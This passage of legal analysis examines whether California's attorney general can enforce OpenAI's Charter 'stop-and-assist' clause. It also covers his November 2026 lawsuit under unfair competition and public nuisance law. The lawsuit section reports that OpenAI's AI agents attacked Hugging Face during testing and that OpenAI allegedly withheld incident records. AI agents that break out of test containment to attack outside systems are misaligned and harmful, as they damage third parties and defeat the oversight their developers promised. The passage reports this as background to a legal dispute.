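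Bonta should win that argument. If OpenAI could publish whatever it chose, the clause would promise nothing, and courts try not to read an agreement in a way that makes part of it meaningless. The memorandum also makes OpenAI's agreement to keep its headquarters in California explicitly subject to its directors' duties and the nonprofit's ability to advance the mission, but the parties attached no such exception to the Charter clause. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue that its directors could drop the clause because they had come to think it bad for humanity, even though Altman and Brockman have published serious reasons for thinking so. It could ask Bonta to agree to a change, and he might.

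Another argument rests on the PBC's certificate, under which directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. OpenAI put the stop-and-assist clause under "Long-term safety". If a judge agreed that deleting the clause was a safety decision, the directors could not defend the deletion by saying that investors wanted it. OpenAI would probably reply that whether to compete is a business question, and the attorneys general did not define safety issues precisely enough to rule out that reply.

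The law can probably stop OpenAI from deleting the Charter's most demanding promise, but it probably can't make OpenAI keep it. If Bonta won a case over a deletion, the court would probably order OpenAI to restore the paragraph. OpenAI would be more likely to leave the clause in place and never act on it, which would be much harder to challenge. Bonta would have to rely on the weaker wording about the principles the PBC "will use", and prove that a rival met the clause's conditions using evidence that only the two companies hold. Judges are also reluctant to order a company to carry out a vague promise that they would have to supervise, and this one would involve helping a competitor, which could raise antitrust problems.

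The Charter's broader promises are a little easier to use, though nobody could sue OpenAI for failing to be cooperative enough. If the Foundation's directors ignored obvious conflicts of interest or a known danger, an attorney general could cite the Charter to show what they had said the mission required. The claim would be that they had breached their ordinary duties of loyalty and care, which courts know how to apply.

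### California's lawsuit of November 2026

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. He filed in San Francisco Superior Court, which he and OpenAI had chosen for disputes about the memorandum, but he sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than to enforce the memorandum. The complaint's introduction mentions neither the Charter nor the memorandum.

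California's unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. Those assurances described what OpenAI was doing at the time, so a judge can compare them with the company's records. It would be much harder to prove that OpenAI deceived anyone by committing in the Charter to do "the research required to make AGI safe". Bonta could still use the Charter as background to show how long OpenAI had presented itself as careful.

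A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers the wider community, such as a polluted river or a blocked road. Several California cities and counties used public nuisance law to make paint companies pay towards removing lead paint from old homes. A company can create a nuisance without breaking a promise, so Bonta does not need the Charter for this claim. He needs to show that testing dangerous models without adequate barriers is an unreasonable threat to the public, including people who have never used OpenAI's products.

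Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking civil penalties. The memorandum contains none, which may be one reason he sued under other laws. He and OpenAI had agreed in 2025 that the memorandum would not affect their rights in any other litigation, so signing it did not limit his right to bring this suit.

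OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. If other laboratories run the same risks, that is a reason to sue them too, and it may also help OpenAI argue that its conduct was normal for the industry. But Bonta's case is mainly about what OpenAI knew and said before July, which later improvements do not change.

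Bonta named both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC as defendants, which puts him in an awkward position because he is also responsible for protecting the Foundation's charitable assets. Any penalty the Foundation pays will come out of money meant for the public, and a penalty on the PBC will reduce the value of the Foundation's shares. An order to change OpenAI's testing would avoid most of that problem. The Florida Attorney General, who has sued both organisations under Florida's consumer protection law, does not supervise the Foundation in the same way.

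Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding incident records. That accusation overlaps with the memorandum, in which OpenAI agreed to give his office "timely information about its operations" for their regular meetings. He could ask to add a claim based on the memorandum or the Charter to the existing case. A judge might then have to rule on what OpenAI owes the state under the Charter, which no court has yet done.
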